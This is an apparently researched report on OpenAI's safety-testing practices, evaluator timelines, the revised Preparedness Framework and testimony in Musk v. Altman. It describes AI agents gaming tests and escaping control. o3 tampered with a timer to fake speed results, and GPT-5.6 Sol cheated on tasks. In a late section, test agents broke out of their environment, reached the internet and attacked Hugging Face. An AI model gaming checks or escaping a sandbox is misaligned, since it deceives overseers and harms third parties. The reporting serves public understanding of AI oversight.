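In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. Adler wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that no other company had committed to this, and he called OpenAI's vision "truly laudable and great". But he could not tell from the public reports whether OpenAI was keeping this promise. He told Criddle that "the public deserves to know" if it was not, and that AI companies could be underestimating the worst risks of their models. Criddle reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model and had never published results from such tests for o1 or o3-mini.

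Adler's testimony is unusual because he based his criticism on public documents, so readers can check it without having to trust him. He left OpenAI before it launched o3-mini or o3 and had no direct view of how the company tested them, but he knew from experience what to look for. He had a stake in the wider dispute, though this does not affect what the system cards contain. He was one of the twelve former employees who filed the brief in Musk's lawsuit, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, and he had started a newsletter on AI safety.

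OpenAI's system cards support Adler's account. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* found that the only fine-tuning result in the o3-mini card was for GPT-4o, on one biological task. In the o3 card, which came out after Criddle's article, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had used custom training to bring out the model's abilities, and gave the helpful-only version as its example. The card reports biology results for that version and the launch version, but none for an o3 trained on biology. OpenAI may have run such a test without publishing it, a possibility Adler acknowledged.

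The omission mattered more for o3 than it would have for GPT-4o, because o3 came close to OpenAI's limit. ProtocolQA, one of the biology tests, has 108 questions in which the model must explain how to fix serious errors in laboratory procedures. The median expert scored 42% and the experts' consensus answers scored 54%. The only version of o3 to beat the median was a helpful-only model with internet access, and no version reached the consensus score. METR (2025) pointed out that this was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not passed the expert baseline. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have earned a "high" grade. A modest gain from fine-tuning might have taken o3 past the ProtocolQA baseline, though OpenAI does not treat any single score as decisive.

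OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning tests and that its methods were the best it could manage. A better defence is that the public cannot freely retrain a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) stay on OpenAI's servers, so an attacker would first have to steal them. But Saunders' testimony about security makes theft harder to dismiss, and a fine-tuned model also gives early warning of what the next ordinary model may do. OpenAI also had not limited its promise to models that outsiders could retrain.

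In a comment under Adler's post, Kokotajlo wrote that when his team at OpenAI began work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, he told colleagues the tests would be "worse than useless" if they never came to include fine-tuning. By his account, everyone agreed that they would include it eventually and use weaker methods in the meantime. He was describing conversations he took part in, but nobody has published a record of them.

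OpenAI did run full tests of this kind a few months later. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned first o4-mini and then gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study* (2025) reports the company's finding that gpt-oss still did not reach the "high" level. So the method was workable, and OpenAI was willing to fund it when the danger of misuse was most obvious.

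METR reviewed those experiments and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. One was to train on material closer to ProtocolQA, so OpenAI added a set of laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. Another was to check ProtocolQA itself. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days, which ruled out longer studies however useful they might have been.

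### Testing an earlier version

A former OpenAI technical employee told Criddle that it was bad practice for the company to test "checkpoints", which are versions of a model saved before the end of training, and then release a slightly different model. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

The objection is only partly right for o3-mini. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it ran red-teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants on a near-final checkpoint, and all other tests on the final model. The launched version used the same base model, with small improvements from later training. OpenAI judged that the earlier results remained valid, which is plausible for changes that small.

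OpenAI followed a similar pattern with o3. It ran tests throughout training and finished with automated tests of the versions it meant to launch. METR worked on earlier checkpoints, and testers looking for weaknesses in how the model handled images used near-final ones. In both cases the automated tests covered the final model, while much of the slower human work covered earlier versions. If testers need two weeks with a model and the company wants to launch within days of finishing it, they have to start on an unfinished version.

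The gap between the model tested and the model released can be larger. Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the December 2024 system card for o1 was largely not about the model OpenAI released. He thought the published scores were too poor to be a serious measure of even an earlier checkpoint of o1. He noticed the mismatch only after drafting his review, which suggests that OpenAI had not made it very clear.

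On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, which would have let readers check some details of its safety testing. OpenAI said it did not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

### How long outside evaluators had

Some outside evaluators publish their dates, so readers can check the Financial Times' claim without relying on former employees. Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which its compiler produced with Anthropic's Claude and then spot-checked. The 15-day figure for o3 is in OpenAI's own system card.

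| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Published time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, starting four weeks before release |
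| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days, with two earlier checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not published |

Criddle wrote in her article that some testers had "less than a week", while METR had longer with o3. These accounts can both be true because OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints first and launch candidates later. Someone who began with a launch candidate could have had only a few days.

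None of these windows is close to six months. But nobody has published how long the outside evaluation of GPT-4's autonomy took, so there is no directly comparable GPT-4 figure for METR's work on later models. The compilation says only that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch. The sharp fall had already happened by September 2024. METR's shortest windows all came before the Financial Times article, and its time with GPT-5 was the longest in the table. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 may not be a step back, because its biology tests may need less time than METR's tests.

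OpenAI was not unusually hasty compared with its competitors. METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Criddle's sources blamed competition for OpenAI's hurry, and Anthropic's short testing periods are what one would expect if they were right.

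The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a standard independent of any company's habits. Its drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. Only GPT-5 comes close to this standard. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, a span of 20 business days if METR kept its access until the day before the launch. METR's evaluation took about three weeks of that time.

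Evaluators depend on OpenAI for permission to publish as well as for access. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) reproduces contract terms that require assessors to submit their work for written approval. OpenAI offers to pay them, but never on condition of a particular result. METR wrote that it changed no conclusions in its gpt-oss review, but it removed a comparison with an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request. If OpenAI refused an evaluator adequate time, the public might not learn of it from the evaluator.

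### When a shorter test finds as much

OpenAI's defence that automation shortened its testing is sound for the large part that computers can run quickly, such as the hacking challenges. For o3, the company used 350 multiple-choice questions on virology and more than 100 hacking challenges, with 16 attempts at each. An older model, o1-preview, marked written answers about biological threats, after OpenAI had checked its marks against those of a biosecurity expert.

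Building such tests is slow, but OpenAI can reuse them. It had 19 scientists with doctorates answer the ProtocolQA questions to set the human baseline, and it doesn't need to repeat that for each new model. GPT-4's testers had few ready-made tests like this. Some of the time OpenAI has saved since then is therefore probably due to greater efficiency, and comparing months with days overstates the loss.

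Tests become less useful as models improve, though. OpenAI noted that its written biology questions were approaching saturation, meaning that models score so high on them that the results are little help in assessing the next model. Experts then have to spend months designing a harder test, and automation does little to shorten that work.

Rushed testing does more damage when the results depend on how hard the testers try. OpenAI wrote in the o3 system card that its evaluations gave only a lower bound on what the model could do, because better prompts, more training or different software around the model might reveal more. When a model fails a task, testers have to find out whether it lacks the ability or was stopped by something trivial. When METR tested o1-preview, small changes to the surrounding software improved the model's performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures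 looked fixable when METR's access ended. METR said it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities in the time it had. This is the clearest outside evidence that a short testing period limited what evaluators could conclude, and it comes from an organisation that had good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

People also have to read what the model did. In one METR task, o3 had to make a piece of code run faster, and it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. One method was to alter the timer so that the code appeared to run almost instantly. Without human review, an automated scorer would have recorded these as excellent results.

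By 2026 this had become a serious obstacle. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. It had much better access than in earlier years, because OpenAI had provided the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. The model's cheating was a bigger problem than limited time, although more days might have helped METR design tasks that were harder to cheat on.

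When testers find a way around a safeguard, the company must fix it before anyone can test the fix. In April 2026, OpenAI said that it had dealt with a problem the UK's AI Security Institute had found in GPT-5.5, and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration itself, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). This resembles the objection to testing checkpoints, but it concerns safeguards. A delay might have given the public an independent answer about whether the fix worked.

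Automation has let OpenAI do some things that GPT-4's testers could not. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took anonymised user conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the final reply, and used software to label the results. OpenAI acknowledged that such samples go out of date as people's use changes. The samples should be good at finding faults that appear in ordinary conversation, but they are much less likely to include the person that tests for catastrophic risk are about, the rare expert who spends weeks looking for a way to obtain a weapon. One apparent failure in the same card was actually the software's mistake about translation requests, which OpenAI discovered only by investigating the score.

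METR thought there were better remedies than more days of testing before launch. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), published that January, it recommended testing earlier and forecasting capabilities better, since a model can do harm inside the company before any customer sees it. METR also found that better information could make limited testing time more useful. For GPT-5, an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about how far METR could rely on its results. Both increased METR's confidence, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Three weeks with this information may well have been worth more than a longer period with the model alone.

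### The revised framework

OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it launched o3. It said it revised the framework partly because new reasoning methods let it improve models with less training, so it was releasing them more often and wanted tests quick enough to keep up. It would also run slower studies, which it called "periodic deeper dives", to confirm that the quick tests still worked. OpenAI thus adopted as policy much of what Criddle's sources had complained about. The Safety Advisory Group decides when a slower study is needed, so OpenAI could release several models between one study and the next.

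The framework also has a section on "marginal risk", meaning the danger a release adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

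A reasonable argument for the clause is that strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent little harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. But two companies with such a clause could take turns lowering their standards, each citing the other. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the rival slows that process but doesn't rule it out. The clause applies to safeguards and does not permit shorter tests. Still, OpenAI had put in writing that a competitor's launch could change its safety decisions, which makes the anonymous accounts of competitive pressure easier to believe.

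*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) concentrated on the downgrading of persuasion. Adler focused on OpenAI's dropped promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models. He wrote on X that he was "overall happy" to see an update but that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Only days earlier, he had said the public deserved to know whether OpenAI was keeping that promise, a question the update made mostly moot.

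*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, called the new document "clearly better but underspecified" and criticized OpenAI for not saying how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. Similarly, when METR reviewed gpt-oss, it asked what score would make a model "high" risk in biology. OpenAI said that it had set thresholds internally in advance but would not share them. Without those thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether a longer test, or a test of a fine-tuned model, would have changed a grade.

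OpenAI still set no minimum time for testing. The next day, 16 April, Adler proposed one in "A 'minimum testing period' for frontier AI", published in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. He argued that safety should not put a company behind. If every developer has to wait, none loses its place by testing properly. Two weeks later he argued for minimum practices that would bind all companies, rather than relying on a "race to the top" in which they compete to be safest. The EU code's period of 20 business days, which came that July, resembles his idea, although the code is voluntary. But a company could let a fixed period pass without doing much, and a small update may not need as long as a new flagship model.

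In May, after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of ChatGPT, Adler ran his own tests on its replacement and described the results as "extremely weird". A minimum testing period would have caught the sycophancy only if someone had used the time to write a test for it.

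## Sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman, April and May 2026

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* reports that by then Musk had two claims left, that the defendants had breached a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

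Safety came up because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, although neither claim was about how the company tests its models. The lawyers chose witnesses who could support that argument. They called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI policy at OpenAI, and used recorded depositions, which are sworn interviews that lawyers conduct before a trial, including those of Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, and Tasha McCauley, a former director. OpenAI's lawyers had a chance to question these witnesses, unlike when Saunders spoke to the Senate.

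Musk was a competitor as well as a former donor. OpenAI argued that he was trying to undercut its growth and help xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk's motives do not make Murati or Campbell less truthful, since neither worked for him. But his lawyers chose which former OpenAI employees to call, and they had no reason to call anyone who thought the safety reviews had gone well.

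### Evidence the judge kept out

On 25 March, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on what each side could show the jury. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) excluded a series of social media posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he was leaving. She did not name him, but the date and description fit Leike's thread. The posts were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court that one side offers as proof of what they assert. Courts usually exclude hearsay because the other side cannot question the person who made the statement.

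Musk's lawyers said they wanted the posts for a different purpose, to show that Musk had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn sooner. The judge did not accept this. Musk had already said that he concluded in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture and hired lawyers that year to investigate. The question of when he knew would later decide the case.

She also excluded a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's 2023 dismissal, along with the parts of McCauley's deposition that quoted it. She limited OpenAI's evidence too, allowing it to say that it had consulted lawyers about the dismissal but not that a prominent law firm had investigated independently.

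Musk's expert on AI safety was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter. The judge allowed him to testify that AI carries substantial risks and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway. She barred his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, partly because he had cited estimates of the chance of human extinction that he had not analysed himself. Russell offered no opinion on OpenAI's safety practices.

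### Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India

It is disputed whether Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the DSB, the joint review board, had approved it. Most of the evidence about the test comes from outside the courtroom.

Microsoft's description of the board suggests that the test needed approval. The company wrote that a model above the agreed threshold needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", and that the board's processes dated from 2021. A trial with some members of the public is smaller than a launch, but it still seems to count as a deployment.

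Some of this was public well before any former employee described it. Mollman (2023) reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had rattled users months before the new Bing launched in February 2023. Microsoft told Semafor in a statement that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That may well be accurate about how the tests began, but it does not identify the model Indian users were talking to two years later.

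| Who | How they knew | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, June 2024 | Others told him | Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval |
| Microsoft, to the New York Times | It ran the tests | The tests did not use GPT-4 |
| Toner, to the Senate, September 2024 | She sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023 | GPT-4 went out in India without the DSB's approval |
| McCauley, in the New Yorker's investigation | Someone told her informally after a board meeting | Altman had not mentioned the test in the meeting |
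| Microsoft, later | It ran the tests | It had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India |

Microsoft's admission is stronger evidence than the other accounts because the company was correcting its own spokesman, Frank Shaw, to its own disadvantage. Kokotajlo, Toner and McCauley agree with one another, but they may have heard about the test from the same few people. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft confirmed the model and the country, but the claim that the DSB had not approved the test still depends on former OpenAI staff and directors, and on the journalists who interviewed them.

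The test is much less clear evidence about OpenAI, since Microsoft ran it against OpenAI's advice. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also warned Microsoft that the early model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers if Microsoft built it into Bing. Microsoft openly favoured trying products on the public. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab".

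The accounts of what people at OpenAI knew about the India test are hard to reconcile. Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI advised against the test and that Microsoft did not disclose it to OpenAI's leadership. If OpenAI advised against it, someone there must have known it was planned. Perhaps staff who dealt with the DSB objected and assumed that Microsoft would wait, in which case Altman may have had nothing to tell his board at the time. But *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises the journalist Keach Hagey's account of Altman's dismissal, lists the test among the things he failed to tell the directors. That makes sense only if he knew about it.

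The episode is fair evidence that one partner could bypass the DSB without much consequence. OpenAI would have found it hard to punish Microsoft, which it relied on for money and computing power. Hilton's complaint that people at OpenAI largely ignored the lapse is consistent with this.

The GPT-4 release is poor evidence that OpenAI cut its own tests short. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for longer than any other model. Some users in India probably got it before the tests were finished, but there is no sign that OpenAI then ended them early.

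In a related allegation that concerns only OpenAI, Hagey writes that Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If this is accurate, the directors were relying on Altman to tell them whether reviews had taken place, and what he told them was wrong. He may have misunderstood the status of the other two reviews or misled the board. It is unclear from the summary whether OpenAI released the other two enhancements before the DSB approved them, so this is not yet an example of a skipped review.

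### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

Murati's testimony about Altman and the DSB is the most important evidence from the trial on safety review. The court played her recorded deposition on 6 May. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had determined a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She was then asked whether, "as you understand it", Altman had been telling the truth (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*), and she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

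The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to a Business Insider report reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, McCauley named it when she testified that Altman had misled people about whether it needed an internal safety review. OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework that December, so GPT-4 Turbo came out before the Safety Advisory Group existed, when DSB approval was the main formal check on a release.

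It was reasonable to ask a lawyer whether the model needed a new review. The DSB had already reviewed GPT-4, and someone could honestly have argued that its approval covered a cheaper version. Murati complained that Altman had said lawyers concluded no new review was needed when they had not.

Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and had the model go through the DSB anyway, according to TokenFeed, a news digest that is a much weaker source than the court reporters. If that is right, OpenAI did not skip the review of GPT-4 Turbo, because Murati caught the error after Altman gave a false reason for skipping it.

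Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a stronger claim while questioning a later witness. He asserted that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Reports of Murati's deposition support the claim about the false statement, but not the claim that the release went ahead without a review. In Slashdot's extract, McCauley likewise testifies that Altman misled people about the need for a review, which leaves open whether one happened. A dated record of the DSB's decision would settle the matter, and either OpenAI or Microsoft should have one.

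Murati could testify directly to what Altman told her, but she had less direct knowledge of what the lawyers had told him. A lawyer might have made a casual remark that Altman took as a ruling, and Kwon might not have known about it. The lawyer who questioned her allowed for this by asking what her understanding was. Still, she was one of OpenAI's most senior executives and was testifying under penalty of perjury. She also described a specific statement, which is easier to disprove than a general impression of dishonesty.

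Murati left OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, so damage to Altman's reputation might help her. But she testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to explain more fully why they removed him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also did not always side with the safety teams. Fortune's sources said she refused them more time before the GPT-4o launch. Given that record, she had little reason to invent a dispute over a safety review.

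Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyer questioned him about what Murati, Sutskever and Toner had said about him, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman denied trying to "steal a charity" and argued that OpenAI had needed a for-profit structure to raise enough money. He does not appear to have publicly addressed the point about GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department. This is only weak evidence against him, since the lawyers may not have asked him about it.

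Molo put the stronger version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct from a chief executive, even if the model turned out to be safe. He had not investigated whether the conduct took place. As Piedmont Exedra explains, Molo asked him to assume facts that Molo hoped to prove, and Schizer gave his opinion on what they would mean. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far.

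Schizer's fee is a reason for some caution about his opinion, but it matters more that he assumed Molo's version of events, because an opinion that assumes that version adds no evidence for it. His opinion about governance is sensible in itself, since a board can't supervise safety reviews if it can't trust what it hears about them. When a Microsoft lawyer pointed out that he knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer replied that he didn't need to in order to say what a board's duties are. OpenAI later called three experts of its own to rebut him, according to Local News Matters.

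### What the former directors added

McCauley's testimony seems to support Murati's, but it may not be independent evidence, because McCauley could have learned about GPT-4 Turbo from Murati. As a board member, McCauley would not normally have discussed a model's review with the legal department herself. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Murati had shared her doubts about Altman with directors before they dismissed him.

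Toner testified that the directors had worried that Altman was "inserting words into other people's mouths" to get people to do what he wanted. This closely matches what Murati said he did with the legal department, which makes her account more believable, though the directors' worry may have come from the same incident.

Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. This suggests that the distrust was real and long-standing, but it does not show whether any particular model went through its review.

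The former directors also complained about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release happening without any communication with the directors. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but others without those ties had made the same complaint. Two years before the trial, Toner said on a podcast that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024).

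Failing to tell the board about a launch is different from skipping a safety review, though Altman may still have treated his directors badly over ChatGPT. OpenAI's rules do not seem to have required the DSB to approve ChatGPT, since the later GPT-4 was the first model above the approval threshold. The directors' concerns were about Altman's leadership and his relationships with investors, and Toner testified that they had not been worried primarily about ChatGPT's safety. In its summary of the week, Business Insider combined two complaints that need different evidence when it said witnesses described launches "without the proper safety reviews" or the board's knowledge.

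### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Campbell was the only former member of OpenAI's safety and policy staff among the trial's main witnesses, and she appeared in person on 7 May. She joined OpenAI in 2021. The Foresight Institute's 2022 profile describes her as a technical programme manager who led a team of safety specialists working on the responsible use of language models. She later moved into policy research and, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's *Rosie Campbell*, led the Policy Frontiers team, which tried to anticipate neglected policy issues. In her last year at the company she was on the AGI Readiness team, which advised on how to prepare OpenAI and the world for very capable AI.

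She testified that OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity had attracted her, but that the company became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products while she worked there. She was well placed to notice such a change, but her statement is hard to interpret because OpenAI had no mass-market product when she arrived and had one of the world's most popular by the time she left. Products would have taken up a growing share of the company's attention even if it had been doing more safety research every year.

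Campbell was also worried about changes to the board after Altman returned in November 2023. Two independent directors resigned, and she thought their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience". OpenAI partly addressed this concern in 2024, when Zico Kolter took charge of the board's safety committee.

Her main complaint was that OpenAI had disbanded her team. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years. He said that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024), and that he wanted to continue his work with fewer constraints. The same announcement included the news that OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its members to other teams, which Obsolete's *End of an Era* described as "buried". Brundage thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready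 for AGI, but he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find that controversial.

Campbell testified that OpenAI gave team members a chance to find other jobs at the company. She saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, so she left. About half of her team left, according to Business Insider. She told the court that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission if nobody did such work, Piedmont Exedra reports. She had given colleagues much the same reason when she resigned, well before anyone called her as a witness, so she did not develop it for Musk's benefit.

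OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, about five months before it dissolved AGI Readiness. In its account of Campbell's testimony, however, Piedmont Exedra reports that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve AGI Readiness and "also" disband Superalignment. Campbell may have been describing the whole year, and the reporter may have combined the two events. Business Insider reports that the company "eventually" eliminated both teams, which fits the known dates.

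Reporters also disagreed about whom Murati blamed for chaos. Khaleej Times reports that she accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Government attributes the chaos to Musk. Most accounts suggest that she meant Altman, including the questions Dupré quotes about Altman setting executives against one another. Discrepancies like these are a reason to check a trial transcript before relying on any witness's exact words.

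Campbell made several concessions to OpenAI's lawyers. The most useful to them was her opinion that xAI, Musk's company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. That opinion is consistent with her complaint, because OpenAI could be more careful than xAI and still not careful enough. It also makes her a more credible witness, since it embarrassed the side that had called her.

Campbell also accepted that developing commercial AI products takes huge amounts of computing power, of the kind OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. This was important to OpenAI's defence because the company argued that it could not have pursued its mission without raising commercial sums of money. But Campbell said such computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

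Campbell, who criticised how OpenAI had changed under Altman, had also signed the November 2023 staff letter demanding his return. She said she had feared that OpenAI would otherwise end up inside Microsoft, and had understood his return to be "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate". Murati gave a similar reason for wanting him back. Most of OpenAI's staff signed the letter, but at least some did so because they thought Altman's return was less dangerous than the alternative, so the letter is not reliable evidence that they had confidence in his record on safety.

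OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell whether she had any idea how she had ended up in the courtroom, but withdrew the question after Musk's side objected. Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, thought the question was fair. Campbell had not been an executive or a director, and she had not witnessed any decision about Musk's donations. Lopatto found it hard to take Campbell seriously.

Lopatto's objection is a strong one when judging how much Campbell could help Musk's case. Campbell is more useful as a witness to how OpenAI's priorities changed, because she worked there for more than three years and saw her own team end. She had taken a side before the trial. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) lists her among the twelve former employees who offered the court a brief in April 2025. The judge declined to accept it,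 so Campbell's testimony was the first time one of the twelve raised such concerns before the jury under questioning.

Campbell's reported testimony offers little support for the narrower claim that OpenAI compressed its testing. The AGI Readiness team advised on policy and did not run pre-release tests, so OpenAI could have dissolved it and still given testers ample time with every new model. Dissolving the team removed some of the employees most likely to ask whether the tests were good enough, but this effect is indirect, and nobody has shown that it changed a launch.

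### The verdict

The jury found for the defendants on 18 May after deliberating for less than two hours, concluding that Musk had sued too late. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reports that the first questions on the judge's eight-question form were about the time limit and could end the case. To succeed against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, Musk had to have learned of the alleged breach after August 2021. For his claim against Microsoft, the date was November 2021.

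The jurors therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled Murati, whether Microsoft had bypassed the DSB or whether OpenAI had tested its models properly. Even without the time limit, they might have treated the safety evidence only as background to the question of whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. OpenAI's victory is not a finding that its former employees were wrong. The jurors reached their verdict in two hours after three weeks of testimony, but that speed doesn't suggest that they disbelieved the former employees, because they only had to decide when Musk had learned of a change in OpenAI's structure.

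The jury was also only advisory, which is unusual. The judge made the final decision, adopting the jury's finding and dismissing the claims the same day. Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. Musk said he would appeal. The appeal judges would first consider whether he sued in time. Appeal courts do not normally hear witnesses, so Murati, Kwon and Altman would be unlikely to face further questions about GPT-4 Turbo unless Musk won a new trial.

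## Resignations and dismissals of safety staff, autumn 2026

In July 2026, two months after the verdict in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed that during a safety test its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had left the test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had been running routine tests of hacking ability on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, internal-only research model. Staff had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the full extent of the models' abilities. The agents began exchanging messages through an internal software store, then used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. They attacked Hugging Face to get information that would help them complete the tests.

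OpenAI published that report in late August. By then it was clear that the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal records and published their own findings, though they called their investigation "brief". In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that the agents had hijacked user accounts on Hugging Face as early as May. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) lists further incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. Koch, who works with AI whistleblowers, adds that OpenAI disclosed the July breach only after Hugging Face had announced it.

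The breach happened because a test was under way, and a longer test with the same weak monitoring would have given the agents more time to escape, so the breach does not show that OpenAI shortened a test. OpenAI also argued that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. But the incident gave current and former staff a reason to speak about how the company ran its tests, and some did so within a few weeks of one another.

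### A warning about monitoring during tests

The evidence closest to the claim about testing came from two people who apparently still worked at OpenAI. On 29 September the New York Times reported that they had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during capability tests. According to The Straits Times' version of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces that part of the story and calls for OpenAI's management to be replaced.

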